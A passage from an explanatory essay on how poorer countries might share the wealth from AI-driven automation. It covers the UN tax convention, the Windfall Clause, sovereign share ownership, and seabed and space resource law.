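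Countries still disagree widely over what the UN tax convention should require. *UN tax convention* (2025), a regularly updated page by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, reports that African countries want the convention to require measures against harmful tax practices, while the draft only calls on countries to explore them. Mexico, Switzerland and several EU members opposed the change. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, and other countries would find it hard to tax American AI companies without its cooperation.

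Even a strict convention might raise little for the people who need it most. A tax on a foreign company's sales in a country brings in nothing if people there can't afford to buy anything. Korinek and Stiglitz discussed using a formula to divide a company's worldwide profits between countries, and warned that one based only on sales could disadvantage poor countries. Under a formula based on population, Nigeria could tax almost 3 per cent of the profits, but the countries where the owners live would have to agree.

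### Promises from companies and shares abroad

AI companies could promise to share their profits with the world without waiting for a treaty. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that companies sign a binding commitment to give away part of any extremely large profits, such as those above 1 per cent of world output. Signing early would cost little because no company expects to earn that much soon.

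Suppose a company promised to give away 20 per cent of any profits that fell between 1 and 10 per cent of world output, and half of any profits above that. If it made a profit equal to 5 per cent of today's output of about $120 trillion, it would owe $960 billion, or about $120 for each person in the world. If world output grew tenfold and the company's profits equalled half of it, the company would owe more than $30,000 per person.

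The commitment would be hardest to enforce when it was worth the most, because a company that earned half of the world's income might have more power than any court, or might have moved its profits to another company that never signed. No leading AI company is known to have adopted the clause. In 2019 OpenAI made a related promise to cap its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and leave the rest to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A non-profit called the Windfall Trust has since taken up the wider idea of sharing AI's gains internationally.

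Poor countries could also buy a share of the AI economy. In the interview with Patel, Trammell advised them to start now, either through national funds or by helping their citizens buy shares. If full automation brings high returns, even small savings could eventually support many people. But the poorest countries have the least to invest, and Patel doubted that Nigeria owned much of companies such as Anthropic.

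Like Norway's fund, these countries' funds would depend on foreign governments to honour their shares. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. A foreign government that sided with the owners could do the same to a poor country's fund, and that country's citizens could not vote that government out.

### The deep seabed and outer space

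Some resources lie outside every country, so poor countries can claim a share without asking for anyone's property. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declares the minerals of the deep seabed to be the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority controls mining there and must share the financial benefits fairly, with particular regard for developing countries.

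The convention also reserves some of the minerals themselves. A company from a rich country can propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal value. The Authority then chooses one half to keep for itself or for developing countries. The company has no reason to make one half worse, because it might get that half. However, a poor country would still need machines to mine the reserved half.

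The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025, before anyone had begun commercial mining of the deep seabed, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law, bypassing the Authority.

The rules for space are weaker. The Outer Space Treaty (1967) forbids countries from claiming any part of space, including the Moon, as territory, and states that exploration should benefit all countries. But it doesn't specify how to share what anyone extracts. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell materials they obtain in space. The Moon Agreement (1979) calls for sharing the benefits of the Moon's resources, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

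Under the Outer Space Treaty, a country keeps jurisdiction over the objects it registers, so it could tax a data centre in orbit. Owners might then register their machines wherever taxes are lowest, as many shipowners already do.

These gaps could matter a great deal, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson argued that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by taking most of the solar system's energy before the others caught up. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of these resources, or nearly all of them if being first gave it a decisive advantage. Poor countries would find it easier to negotiate a guaranteed share now, while the leading countries still don't know which of them will reach these resources first.
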